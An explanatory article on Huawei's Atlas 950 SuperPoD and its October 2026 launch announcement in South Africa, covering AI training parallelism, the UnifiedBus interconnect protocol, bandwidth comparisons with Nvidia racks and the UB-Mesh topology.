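# Huawei's SuperPoD server architecture for AI and its Atlas 950 launch

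## What did Huawei announce in October 2026?

Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computers that also designs its own AI processors, called Ascend. It sells the cards, servers and larger systems that contain these processors under the Atlas brand. Its biggest systems are SuperPoDs, which connect many servers so tightly that software can treat them as one computer. The Chinese industry also calls such a system a supernode.

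In late October 2026, Huawei said at AI Expo Africa in Sandton, Johannesburg, that it would launch "Atlas AI" towards the end of the year. Clinton George, a solution architect in Huawei's computing sales department, made the announcement and said the range is based on the SuperPoD architecture. He said, "This is not a replacement for anything. It is an alternative." Gibson (2026) reported the talk in *Huawei shakes up AI with new server architecture*, published by the South African trade publication IT-Online on 29 October. The article names no competitor, but most buyers of AI servers outside China will have Nvidia's machines in mind.

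George described products ranging from single AI cards to equipment for large data centres. The flagship is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. A smaller air-cooled server, the Atlas 850E, was due "in the next weeks", and Huawei would also sell an all-in-one appliance with ready-made settings for more than 60 uses. George said customers could expand a system without replacing what they already had, and nobody would force them onto proprietary systems. The value of that last promise depends on how hard it is to move existing software to Ascend chips.

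In its launch announcement, Huawei (2025) says the Atlas 950 has both liquid cooling and cableless electrical connections. Gibson writes in the article that it comes in either a water-cooled or a cableless configuration, which looks like a slip.

### What is inside an AI server

An ordinary server contains one or more central processing units (CPUs), which handle all kinds of instructions, along with main memory, solid-state drives and a network card. An AI server also has accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Huawei's accelerators are neural processing units (NPUs), which do the same job as Nvidia's graphics processors. The CPUs still run the operating system, prepare data and assign work to the accelerators. Each computing cabinet in the Atlas 950 holds 64 NPUs and 16 CPUs, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC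 2026释放的信号* (Tao, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168.

An NPU can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so chip makers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory, right beside the processor. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu, lists one of the new chips, the Ascend 950DT, with 144 gigabytes of HBM and a reading speed of 4 terabytes per second. At that speed, the chip takes 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory.

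A chip uses this memory differently when training a model than when running one. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token. Software then measures the error, calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly. This repeats over enormous quantities of text. Many chips share the work, each handling its own portion of the data or of the model, and they have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the parameters.

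Inference with a language model has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can work on it in parallel, and the limit is usually its arithmetic speed. In the second, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, and for each one the chip must again fetch from memory the model's parameters and the stored intermediate results for the earlier text (the KV cache). If a model fills the 144 gigabytes of an Ascend 950DT and uses all its parameters for every token, one pass through memory takes 36 milliseconds. This limits a single conversation to about 28 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic. Operators partly compensate by serving many conversations in each pass.

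Huawei has built its product line around this difference. Xu announced two chips that have the same processor die but different memory. The Ascend 950PR uses a cheaper type of HBM and is designed for prefill and recommendation systems. The Ascend 950DT uses a faster type and is designed for decode and training.

Data sheets for such chips list speeds "in FP8" or "in FP4". FP stands for floating point, a way of writing numbers that uses some of the bits for the size of the number and the rest for its digits. FP8 uses 8 bits and can represent at most 256 values, while FP4 uses 4 bits and can represent 16. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte in FP8, which would fill the memory of seven Ascend 950DT chips. In FP4 they would fit on four, not counting the working memory the model also needs. Chips also process shorter numbers faster. Xu said the Ascend 950 would reach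 1 petaflops (a million billion operations per second) in FP8 and 2 petaflops in FP4. However, FP4 rounds numbers more coarsely, which can make a model less accurate. A reader who compares one maker's FP4 figure with another's FP8 figure will be off by a factor of two.

Links between chips also have a bandwidth, the amount of data they carry per second, and a latency, the delay before the data arrives. Sales material tends to conflate the two. Round-trip latency is the time a chip waits for a reply. Huawei says it has raised bandwidth from roughly 100 gigabytes per second to terabytes per second and cut round-trip latency from 7 microseconds to 2, according to a press release published on the trade site Total Telecom as *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026). AI programs send both large and small messages. A gigabyte takes 10 milliseconds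 to transfer at 100 gigabytes per second and 1 millisecond at one terabyte per second, so a few microseconds of delay hardly matter. Ten kilobytes take only a tenth of a microsecond to transfer even on the slower link, so nearly all of the time is spent waiting and only lower latency helps.

### Thirteen months of earlier launches

The Sandton talk contained nothing new to people who follow Huawei. Xu dates the company's first SuperPoD, the Atlas 900 A3, which connects up to 384 older Ascend 910C chips, to March 2025. Huawei publicly launched the architecture on 18 September 2025 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai. Yang Chaobin, head of Huawei's information and communications technology business, presented the Atlas 950 there, together with air-cooled servers, an AI card and a SuperPoD for general-purpose computing. In his keynote the same day, Xu released the technical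 specifications of the connecting protocol, UnifiedBus 2.0, and promised the Atlas 950 for the fourth quarter of 2026, which matches George's "towards the end of this year".

On 1 March, Huawei (2026) presented the Atlas 950 and the Atlas 850E to the global market at MWC Barcelona, a mobile industry trade show. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* again put the commercial rollout in the fourth quarter.

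Tao distinguishes that overseas launch from the first appearance of a real machine, in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Li (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes an Atlas 950 on display on 17 July with 1,024 NPUs, an eighth of the maximum of 8,192 that Huawei advertises. Tao counted 16 computing cabinets. A photograph in Xinhua's *Domestic AI supernode products draw attention at World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2026) shows visitors looking at the machine on 19 July.

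On 17 September 2026, again at Huawei Connect, Huawei (2026) named the computing design behind the machines Peerium. The company's statements that day about the machines' progress seem to conflict. According to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), deputy chairman Wang Tao said in his keynote that SuperPoDs with the Ascend 950 were already in commercial use at scale. Xu told international journalists, in a question-and-answer session that Huawei (2026) later summarised, that SuperPoDs with the Ascend 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Both may be true if Wang was counting smaller systems that use the 950PR, which reached the market first. But Xu's 2025 keynote specifies the 950DT for the flagship Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so his 2026 answer is the better guide to that system's progress.

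George also said in October that the architecture has had "real market validation". Huawei reported more than 300 SuperPoDs deployed by September 2025, more than 750 in commercial use by July 2026 and more than 1,000 deployed by September 2026. All of these are the older type with Ascend 910C chips. These deployments are decent evidence that customers, at least in China, will buy a SuperPoD and that Huawei can build one with 384 chips. The Atlas 950, which has a new chip, a revised protocol and a maximum size more than twenty times as large, has no comparable record yet.

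The South African announcement extended an existing sales campaign to a new audience. The definition of a SuperPoD in Gibson's article matches the one in Caijing's account of Wang's keynote almost clause for clause. iAfrica reports that Tony Wu, a vice president in Huawei's computing sales department, made a similar pitch covering AI cards, enterprise data centres and large data centres at an event that also featured Egypt's New Capital. Wang said the first Ascend 960 chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, so a customer who orders at the South African launch may see a successor chip within months.

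### Three things called "architecture"

Gibson's headline refers to a "new server architecture". Huawei uses the word "architecture" freely, applying it to a family of machines, a protocol and a theory of computation, and the evidence for each is different.

At Yang's September 2025 launch, "SuperPoD architecture" meant the design of the machines, or how Huawei arranges boards, cabinets, cooling and links so that many servers work as one. This is the sense that matters to a customer in Johannesburg, because it describes the products on offer.

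UnifiedBus, or Lingqu in Chinese, is a protocol, a set of rules that processors, memory, storage and switches use to exchange data. The release that Baldock published calls it an "interconnect architecture". Customers do not buy it separately. Huawei has published the specifications, and other manufacturers may build parts that follow them.

Peerium, the most abstract of the three, is an idea about computing that one can judge separately from the Atlas hardware. Huawei describes it as an architecture that would let a million processors work as one machine, through nested parallel work, shared memory addresses and peer-to-peer links. Its central part is Nested BSP, a scheme for organising programs in which processors work, exchange results and wait for each other in repeated rounds, with smaller rounds inside larger ones.

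According to Huawei's September 2026 release, UnifiedBus makes Peerium possible, and the Atlas 950 is the first generation of products built on Peerium. Research on UnifiedBus began in 2019, by Xu's account, and Huawei was already delivering SuperPoDs a year and a half before it announced the name Peerium. Gibson's article mentions neither Peerium nor UnifiedBus. Evidence that UnifiedBus, Peerium or the Atlas 950 works doesn't prove that the other two do. A thousand working SuperPoDs of 384 chips show that an earlier version of the protocol works at that size, but they are little evidence of how it would perform with a million processors.

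### After the announcement

News searches up to 6 December 2026 found no report that the South African launch has taken place. The Africa Tech Festival, held in Cape Town from 16 to 19 November, was an obvious occasion for it. On 27 November, Huawei (2026) described its part in the festival as a presentation of its 2030 network vision for African operators. A later account, Huawei's *Advancing the intelligent Africa* (2026), mentions computing and storage among the displays, and the launches it describes are a 5G initiative and a white paper on building data centres. The lack of reports does not mean the launch is delayed, since George had only said "towards the end of this year".

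It is also unclear whether George meant that Huawei would present the machines, start taking orders or start shipping hardware. Gibson's article includes no prices, delivery dates or customers, and leaves out which Ascend chips the South African machines would contain. A buyer may have to wait many months between a presentation and a delivery, especially since Xu had said in September that Huawei could not yet meet demand in China and was sending only limited volumes abroad.

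The size of the machines is missing too. George said that customers could fit an Atlas 950 to their workload, and Huawei describes it as growing in steps of 64 NPUs up to 8,192. The largest version has 128 times as many NPUs as the smallest, so the price, floor space and electricity bill also differ widely. An Atlas 950 in South Africa could be anything from a single cabinet in a bank's data centre to a national AI facility.

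## Why join thousands of chips into one machine?

A large model needs many chips because it does not fit into one chip's memory and would take far too long to train on one. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Even in FP8, they take up 671 gigabytes, nearly five times the memory of an Ascend 950DT. Training takes much more memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. For a model of this size, that is nearly 11 terabytes, the memory of 75 such chips.

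Training time is an even bigger problem. Meta's Llama 3 took 54 days to train on 16,000 processors, according to *UB-Mesh*, a Huawei paper on data-centre networks (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A single processor with unlimited memory would have needed almost 2,400 years.

Models also keep growing. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, told journalists in September 2026 that the largest had reached about 5 trillion parameters. He expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to aim for 10 to 40 trillion within two years (母, 2026, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*). At 16 bytes each, 40 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 4,400 Ascend 950DT chips. Training a model of this size will take thousands of chips, whoever makes them. How tightly the chips must be joined depends on what data they exchange and how often.

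### Six ways to split the work

A language model is a stack of layers (61 in DeepSeek-V3), and every token passes through all of them in order. Between layers, a token is a list of numbers (about 7,000 in DeepSeek-V3). To divide the work among chips, engineers can split individual layers, put different layers on different chips, or split the text, and they usually combine several of these methods.

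Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes a partial result, and the chips must add up these results before the next operation can start. This happens several times in every layer, so delays matter more here than anywhere else. Liao and colleagues say the group usually consists of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips.

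Expert parallelism splits "mixture of experts" models across chips. Some layers of these models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Because the experts are on different chips, the chips must send every token to its experts in each of these layers and then collect the results, so any chip may have to send data to any other.

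Context parallelism, also known as sequence parallelism, splits the text so that each chip processes a stretch of tokens. Processing a token depends on the earlier text, so in every layer the chips pass around the intermediate results for their stretches. They move more data as the text gets longer.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a few whole layers of the model, like stations on an assembly line. Each station passes its results only to its neighbour, once for each portion of the training data. Some chips sit idle while the line fills and empties. Zhao and colleagues recorded about 2 seconds of idle time in a 20-second training step.

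Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different portion of the training text. The groups exchange only their corrections to the parameters, once per training step. Fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing a fraction of the parameters on each chip. The chips collect the missing parameters from each other before computing each layer, and combine and share out the corrections afterwards. This moves a lot of data, but on a predictable schedule, so a chip can fetch the next layer's parameters while it works on the current layer.

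Exchanges become rarer as the groups grow, as Liao (2026) points out in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, a paper on the theory behind Huawei's machines. In *UB-mesh*, slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, Liao (2025) gives numbers for a model of about 2 trillion parameters trained on million-token texts. The last column of the table shows the shares for another model of 2 trillion parameters, which Liao and colleagues use as an example. Neither source has an entry for the fully sharded kind.

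| Kind of parallelism | Data per exchange | Exchanges | Total | Share | Share in the other example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 762 MB | 11,520 | 8,573 GB | 85.6% | 44.1% |
| Tensor | 180 MB | 7,680 | 1,350 GB | 13.5% | 52.9% |
| Expert | 5.6 MB | 7,680 | 42 GB | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Data | 1,278 MB | 32 | 40 GB | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | 96 MB | 120 | 11 GB | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Data parallelism sends the biggest messages but causes little traffic, because it sends them rarely. Tensor and context parallelism together account for at least 97% of the traffic in both examples. The slides give group sizes of 16 chips for tensor parallelism, 128 for context parallelism and 4 pipeline stages. These multiply to 8,192 chips per copy of the model, which is the maximum size of the Atlas 950. In this example, only data-parallel traffic would have to leave the machine.

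But Huawei chose the example, and the shares depend on how engineers split the model. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the links between its chips were too slow, and it focused most of its effort on the expert traffic.

### The drop at the edge of the rack

In an ordinary cluster, fast scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join the chips within a server or rack, and a slower scale-out network joins the servers or racks to each other. Designers built these networks mainly for data and pipeline parallelism, which send fairly little between servers, according to *UBEP* (2026), a paper on software for expert traffic. When a tensor, context or expert group outgrows the fast links, its many exchanges have to go over the slow network, causing a drop in speed that Liao calls a cliff.

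According to 母, Xu said each chip in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors, has a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second inside the rack and 0.2 outside it, while Huawei's UnifiedBus reaches up to 0.8 between racks. At these rates, a chip needs 10 milliseconds to exchange 18 gigabytes inside Nvidia's rack, 90 between Nvidia's racks and 22.5 between Huawei's.

A link can carry data both ways at once, and manufacturers often add the two directions together. Nvidia describes the 1.8 terabytes per second as bidirectional, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same link at half that, 900 gigabytes per second. For the network outside the rack, Nvidia specifies 800 gigabits per second for each processor in the GB300 version, which is 0.1 terabytes per second each way, or 0.2 in total. Xu therefore counted both directions in both cases, so the ninefold drop is not caused by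 a difference in counting.

It is less clear whether his UnifiedBus figure of 0.8 terabytes per second counts one direction or both. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 lists 1.68 terabytes per second per chip as a bidirectional total. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, cites a Huawei white paper that also lists the Ascend 950's maximum of 2,016 gigabytes per second as bidirectional. So the 0.8 terabytes are probably also a total, with 0.4 each way.

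Xu's comparison also uses an older Nvidia model. The NVL72 now comes in a version called Vera Rubin, which Nvidia says is in full production. Nvidia lists its bandwidth per processor at 3.6 terabytes per second inside the rack. For connections outside the rack, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits per second per processor in each direction, or 0.4 terabytes per second counting both directions.

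| Link | Bandwidth per chip, both directions | Time to send 9 GB and receive 9 GB | Time to send 18 GB one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 (GB300), inside the rack | 1.8 TB/s | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| NVL72 (GB300), between racks | 0.2 TB/s | 90 ms | 180 ms |
| NVL72 (Vera Rubin), inside the rack | 3.6 TB/s | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| NVL72 (Vera Rubin), between racks | 0.4 TB/s | 45 ms | 90 ms |
| UnifiedBus, between racks | up to 0.8 TB/s, probably both directions | 22.5 ms | 45 ms |

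Huawei's speed advantage between racks shrinks from fourfold to twofold against the newer version. Nvidia's links inside the rack are faster than any on the Ascend 950, but its links between racks still run at only one-ninth of that speed.

Software can partly make up for slower links between servers. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced link speeds to comply with export rules. Each chip could send 200 gigabytes per second within its server of eight chips and 50 to other servers. DeepSeek therefore spread its 256 experts over eight servers and had the model choose experts on at most four servers for each token. A token crosses the slow network once per server, then travels over the fast links to the chips that hold its experts. This cut the traffic between servers, but Zhao and colleagues report that communication occupied up to 20 of the processing units on each chip during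 training.

### When faster links help

A chip can often calculate and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek's software splits each batch of work in two, and while one half is computing, the other half is exchanging data. Only the communication that the chip cannot hide in this way costs time:

time per step = computation + communication that does not overlap with it

Suppose a step needs 100 milliseconds of computation and the 18-gigabyte exchange described above. If communication and computation don't overlap, the step takes 190 milliseconds over the GB300's network and 122.5 over UnifiedBus, so the faster link makes the machine 1.55 times as fast. If the chip can overlap up to 80 milliseconds of communication with computation, the times are 110 and 100 milliseconds, and the faster link makes the machine 10% faster. If it can overlap all the communication, the step takes 100 milliseconds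 over either link.

*Co-Fabric* (2026), a paper by engineers at the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems, reports that a machine with 64 processors had two to five times the bandwidth of a common Ethernet-based network but ran the DeepSeek R1 model only 30 to 80% faster. If the smaller speedup came with the smaller bandwidth gain, and the larger with the larger, then about half the running time on the Ethernet-based network was communication that did not overlap with computation. This estimate is rough because the new links also halved the delay.

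The gain can be much larger when a model with many experts writes its answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on DeepSeek-V3's speed with one expert per chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, and each of its roughly 7,000 numbers takes one byte on the way there and two on the way back. For 32 tokens, that makes 6 megabytes, which a network of 50 gigabytes per second carries in 121 microseconds. The transfer happens twice in each of the model's 61 layers, once per half-batch, so every token takes at least 14.76 milliseconds and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. At the 900 gigabytes per second of an NVL72 rack, the minimum falls to 0.82 milliseconds, which allows about 1,200 tokens per second. By the same arithmetic, UnifiedBus between racks, at 400 gigabytes per second each way, would allow about 540.

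Zhao and colleagues call their figure for the NVL72 purely theoretical. It leaves out the delay on each link and any computing time that doesn't overlap with transfers. At 900 gigabytes per second, a layer's transfers take less than 7 microseconds, so the 2 to 3 microseconds of delay that Xu gives for connections between cabinets would matter.

In training, ordinary networks do better than Xu's comparison suggests. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips connected by an InfiniBand network and used about 43% of their peak arithmetic speed, which is good for a cluster of this size. Xu told journalists that everyone would like the same speed inside racks, between racks and even between data centres, but Huawei's own research suggests that training needs less. In that research, Liao and colleagues propose a network that gives most of the bandwidth to neighbouring chips and much less to distant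 ones. In their simulations, it trained models at most 7% more slowly than a costly network with full bandwidth everywhere.

### George's reasons for the demand

In Sandton, George gave three reasons for the demand for SuperPoDs. One was computation after initial training, which he said can grow as much as tenfold. It is unclear from Gibson's wording whether he meant post-training, in which developers refine a model with examples and feedback, or everyday use of the finished model.

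In either case, ten times the computation takes ten times as many chips, but the chips need fast links only if a single task has to span many servers. Everyday use consists of separate conversations, which separate servers can handle. Post-training often involves generating many trial answers, which separate servers can also do. But updating a very large model afterwards raises the same problems as the original training. A company can adapt a medium-sized open model on one server, and Huawei offers the Atlas 850E for post-training. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes the Atlas 850, announced a year earlier, as a server with eight chips.

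Eight Ascend 950 chips together have between 768 and 1,152 gigabytes of memory, depending on the version, so even DeepSeek-V3 fits on them in FP8. A single user needs much less hardware. Zhao and colleagues note that the complete model can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card.

George's second reason was models that handle images, sound and video as well as text. Software turns all of these into tokens, and long videos produce a great many. Training on inputs this long requires context parallelism, which causes most of the traffic in Liao's million-token example. This is a good argument for a SuperPoD, at least for companies that train such models.

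For organizations that only use AI models, the model's design can matter more than the hardware. The stored intermediate results for a million tokens take up 516 gigabytes in Llama 3.1 405B but only 70 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3, which compresses them. A business that processes scanned invoices or short voice recordings will stay far below a million tokens, and one server should be enough.

The third reason was the need for response times under 10 milliseconds in devices such as earphones and glasses. "You cannot achieve this with traditional compute," George said. If he meant the total time from question to answer, a SuperPoD may not achieve it either. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal from Cape Town to Johannesburg and back takes more than 12 milliseconds, before any computing. Such devices need a small model on board or a server nearby.

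He may have meant 10 milliseconds per token. A large model spread over many servers would miss that target on the 50-gigabyte-per-second network in Zhao and colleagues' calculation, but the GB300's network is twice as fast and lowers the minimum time to 7.4 milliseconds. One server can also meet the target for a single user. DeepSeek-V3 needs 37 gigabytes of parameters per token in FP8, and eight Ascend 950DT chips can together read that much in just over a millisecond.

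With many users at once, the tokens need different experts, so the server has to read nearly all 671 gigabytes in each pass. Each read takes eight chips 21 milliseconds and 64 chips less than 3, plus communication time. So George has a point when a large model must answer many people quickly, but a single Atlas 950 cabinet would meet this demand without thousands of chips.

At the end of 2026, the best open models are still some months behind the strongest closed ones, so George overstated the case when he said, in Gibson's paraphrase, that the performance gap has essentially disappeared. Xu was more careful in September. He said that the leading American developers have more computing power, and that perhaps only they know how far they have got. But George's sales argument doesn't require open models to match closed ones. Developers rarely hand over closed models, so companies that buy their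 own servers will mostly run open ones, which are good enough for many business tasks.

### Making do with weaker chips

Huawei also joins so many chips to make up for the weakness of each one. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said that Huawei has no access to advanced process nodes, the manufacturing generations that fit more and faster transistors on a chip. He expected mainland China to lag behind in them for a relatively long time. Huawei's strategy is therefore to use the processes available there and connect more chips. The Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

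Xu presents joining chips together as only partly a response to sanctions. He told journalists in 2026 that Huawei's chip designs are fine and only the domestic manufacturing process holds them back, and that research on connecting chips began before the sanctions. He says work on UnifiedBus began in 2019, the year the United States began restricting sales to Huawei, so it is hard to separate the sanctions from Huawei's other motives.

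Weaker chips also explain why Huawei cares so much about the links between racks. An Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 processors reaches 360 petaflops in FP8, according to SemiAnalysis, while Huawei lists 58.8 for an Atlas 950 cabinet with 64 chips. A job that fits into one Nvidia rack would need six or seven Huawei cabinets to match its arithmetic speed, and much of the traffic that stays inside the Nvidia rack would have to travel between cabinets.

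More chips and links also mean more breakdowns. Liao and colleagues cite an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 processors with about a million optical modules, something would fail at least every half hour, even if each link failed only once in five years.

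## How does UnifiedBus move data between chips?

UnifiedBus (UB) is a single protocol that replaces the several used in an ordinary AI cluster. There, the scale-up and scale-out links use different protocols, such as NVLink and InfiniBand, while PCIe connects the CPU to the accelerators and network cards inside each server. Wherever two kinds of link meet, a device has to translate between them, which takes time.

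### One read, two routes

Suppose a processor needs 64 bytes, the amount it would usually fetch from its own memory in one go, and they are in another server. In a conventional AI cluster, the network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server's card read another server's memory without interrupting the CPU there. The other server first registers the memory with its card and sends over an address and a key. After that, every read takes these steps:

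1. The program writes a request into local memory.
2. It notifies the network card over PCIe.
3. The card fetches the request over PCIe.
4. The card sends a packet to the other server's card.
5. That card reads the 64 bytes over PCIe and sends them back.
6. The local card writes the data into local memory, followed by a completion notice.
7. The program, which has been checking for the notice, finds it and loads the data.

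An engineer who worked on UB's early design lists nearly the same steps for a write in 01.me's *a story of unified bus* (2025), a memoir that he describes as anecdotes. With UB, the read can be a single load instruction, the kind that a program uses for its own memory:

1. The program executes a load from an address that stands for the other server's memory.
2. The UB controller on the processor turns the load into a packet and sends it.
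3. The controller at the other end reads the 64 bytes and sends them back.
4. The load finishes and the program carries on.

This is what engineers mean by memory semantics. The program prepares no request and checks for no notice, and the data never crosses PCIe.

*OpenURMA* (2026) describes an open implementation of UB written without Huawei's code. In that design, a 64-byte load takes 500 nanoseconds, while an RDMA read over Ethernet takes 2,186. A read through UB's own request queue, which works more like RDMA, takes 757 nanoseconds. The queue read therefore still saves about 85% as much time as the load does, mainly because the UB controller sits on the processor instead of behind PCIe. These figures apply to OpenURMA's design, and Huawei's chips may be faster or slower.

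Loads are a poor way to move large amounts of data. A program that waited for each 64-byte load before starting the next would move only 128 megabytes per second. To fill a link of 400 gigabytes per second, it would need more than 3,000 loads in progress at once, or about 400 with the 512-byte loads that Ascend chips support. UB therefore also offers asynchronous reads and writes, which let a program request the transfer of a large block and continue with other work.

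Loads are also riskier than block transfers. If a server fails, it may take down every processor waiting for data from its memory. When a block transfer fails, software can catch the error and try again.

### Sharing addresses

Before a program can load from another server's memory, that server has to mark out a segment of the memory and give it an identifier. The program's server receives the identifier with a starting address and a length, and its memory management unit maps the segment to a range of local addresses. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's earlier 384-chip machine, reports that this setup takes on average one-ninth as long as registering memory for RDMA. Large segments take longer because the chip has to update more entries in its address tables.

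UB treats CPUs, NPUs, memory and drives as equals, an idea that Huawei later built into Peerium. An NPU can fetch data from another server's memory without either server's CPU handling the transfer. In older designs, the CPU starts each transfer and becomes a bottleneck as more accelerators are added. Nvidia's processors can also bypass the CPU. DeepSeek's software has them send requests directly to the network card, though the data still passes through that card.

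If two processors sharing memory keep local copies of the same data and one changes its copy, the other will be working with an old value. According to 01.me, UB lets any number of processors hold a read-only copy, but only one at a time may have the right to write, and the others' copies become invalid before it writes. Asynchronous reads and writes avoid the problem by always going to the original. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) also includes a software component that helps keep copies consistent between servers.

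Programmers still have to think about where data is. On the 384-chip machine, reaching memory two hops away takes up to 11.5 times as long as reaching local memory, according to *UBEP*. Software that spreads a model's work evenly but ignores this difference can slow the whole machine down, because all the chips wait for those with the most distant data. In one common operation, synchronizing the chips can take about 15% of the running time.

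The engineer on 01.me recalls that for years the team had a design for a huge shared memory but no application that clearly needed it. The KV cache, where language models store intermediate results for the tokens they have processed, became that application. When many requests begin with the same long document, servers can fetch these results from a shared pool instead of computing them again. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 gigabytes for a million tokens, which would take 175 milliseconds to transfer at 400 gigabytes per second.

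UB also has uses outside AI. A server that runs out of memory can use a neighbour's, and Huawei describes virtual machines with more than 3 terabytes of memory drawn from several servers. *No Silver Bullet* (2026), a paper on Huawei's GaussDB database, describes how engineers replaced TCP, the internet's standard transport protocol, with UB for traffic between database servers.

### The layers of the protocol

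UnifiedBus (UB) has a specification of more than 500 pages. Like most network protocols, it divides the work of moving data into layers. *Debriefing the Open Innovation Platform for UnifiedBus*, a set of Huawei slides by Wei, shows the five layers above the physical layer.

| Layer | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Function | Loads and stores, block reads and writes, messages |
| Transaction | Individual operations and their order |
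| Transport | Delivery from end to end, including resending and congestion |
| Network | Addresses, routes and the separation of users |
| Data link | Buffer space and errors on a single link |
| Physical | Electrical and optical signals |

UnifiedBus has three address formats of different lengths. One contains a standard internet header, so a switch can pass the packet on to an ordinary Ethernet network. *UnifiedBus over Ethernet (UBoE)* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) explains that two bits control the route in this format. One bit determines whether the network may spread a single flow's packets over several paths, and the other determines whether it may use every available path or only the shortest. A 24-bit number separates users who share a machine, allowing about 16.8 million groups.

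Packets that take different paths can arrive out of order. Suppose a chip sends transfer A and then transfer B, and the network loses part of A. By default, the receiver carries out B as soon as all of B has arrived. If the program has marked B as strongly ordered, B has to wait until the missing part of A arrives and A finishes. The sender can enforce this order, which adds a round trip to each ordered transfer, or the receiver can, which requires memory to hold transfers that arrive early.

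**Flow control.** A sender may transmit over a link only when the receiver has granted it credit for free buffer space, so buffers never overflow. However, this can cause deadlock. If four switches in a ring all have full buffers and each is waiting for the next to free space, none of them can send. UB divides each link into virtual lanes with separate buffers, which prevents this circular waiting as long as packets change lanes according to certain rules.

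Queues can still form without overflowing. In one of UB's congestion schemes, a sender sets a bit in the packet to request more bandwidth. If a switch along the way has none to spare, it sets another bit and writes a recommended speed into the packet. Ethernet networks for RDMA usually mark packets only once a queue has built up, leaving the sender to work out how far to slow down.

The data link layer corrects errors on a single link by resending the data. If a packet still gets lost, the transport layer resends either that packet alone or everything from that packet on. It can do this as soon as it detects a gap or wait for a timer to run out. Waiting makes sense when packets take several paths, because a missing packet may only be late.

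The transport layer also tracks far fewer connections than RDMA does. Suppose a server runs 128 threads and each communicates with 128 threads on each of 1,024 other servers. In basic RDMA, every pair of threads needs its own connection, nearly 16.8 million in all, and the network card soon runs out of memory for them. With UB, each thread has one queue and all threads share one transport channel per remote server, so 128 queues and 1,024 channels are enough. Extensions to RDMA also reduce the number, but 01.me dismisses them as patches.

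However, the fastest loads and stores skip the transport layer. This helps make them fast, but they lose that layer's congestion control and resending, and depend on the data link layer to deliver every packet. Wei writes that larger machines will need new, lightweight ways to control this traffic and lists the problem as a research topic for universities. The gap is significant because Huawei wants to use the protocol with up to a million processors.

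### Version 2.0.1

Huawei released version 2.0.1 of the specification on 30 May 2026, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)*. The update set limits for electrical signals, completed the rules for handling damaged data, and made the rules for mapping memory addresses more precise. The old address rules were vague enough to cause compatibility problems between different manufacturers' products. Huawei also added guidance for writing firmware and drivers, explicit support for ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors, and better routing for clusters of 15,488 chips or more.

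The article should be read with some caution because it is enthusiastic and is the only detailed account of the changes. But Li and colleagues, who are Huawei engineers, confirm that version 2.0 was hard to use in places. Its information on running UB over Ethernet was scattered and left out some necessary details, they write. By this account, version 2.0.1 fixes gaps in the specification and leaves the basic design unchanged.

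### UB-Mesh: which chips connect to which

The cable layout is a separate choice from the protocol. The simplest layout would connect every chip directly to every other, but with 8,192 chips this would take more than 33 million cables. Data centres normally use a Clos network instead, in which two or three tiers of switches give all chips equal bandwidth to each other. This works for any kind of traffic but requires many expensive switches and optical links.

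Huawei's alternative, UB-Mesh, links neighbouring NPUs directly because most training traffic stays between neighbours. A rack contains eight boards with eight NPUs each. Every NPU has direct links to the seven others on its board and to one NPU on each of the seven other boards. It reaches the remaining 49 through a neighbour, since the UB controllers can forward packets. This takes 448 direct connections, compared with 2,016 to connect every pair. Small switches in the rack connect the NPUs to the CPUs and to other racks.

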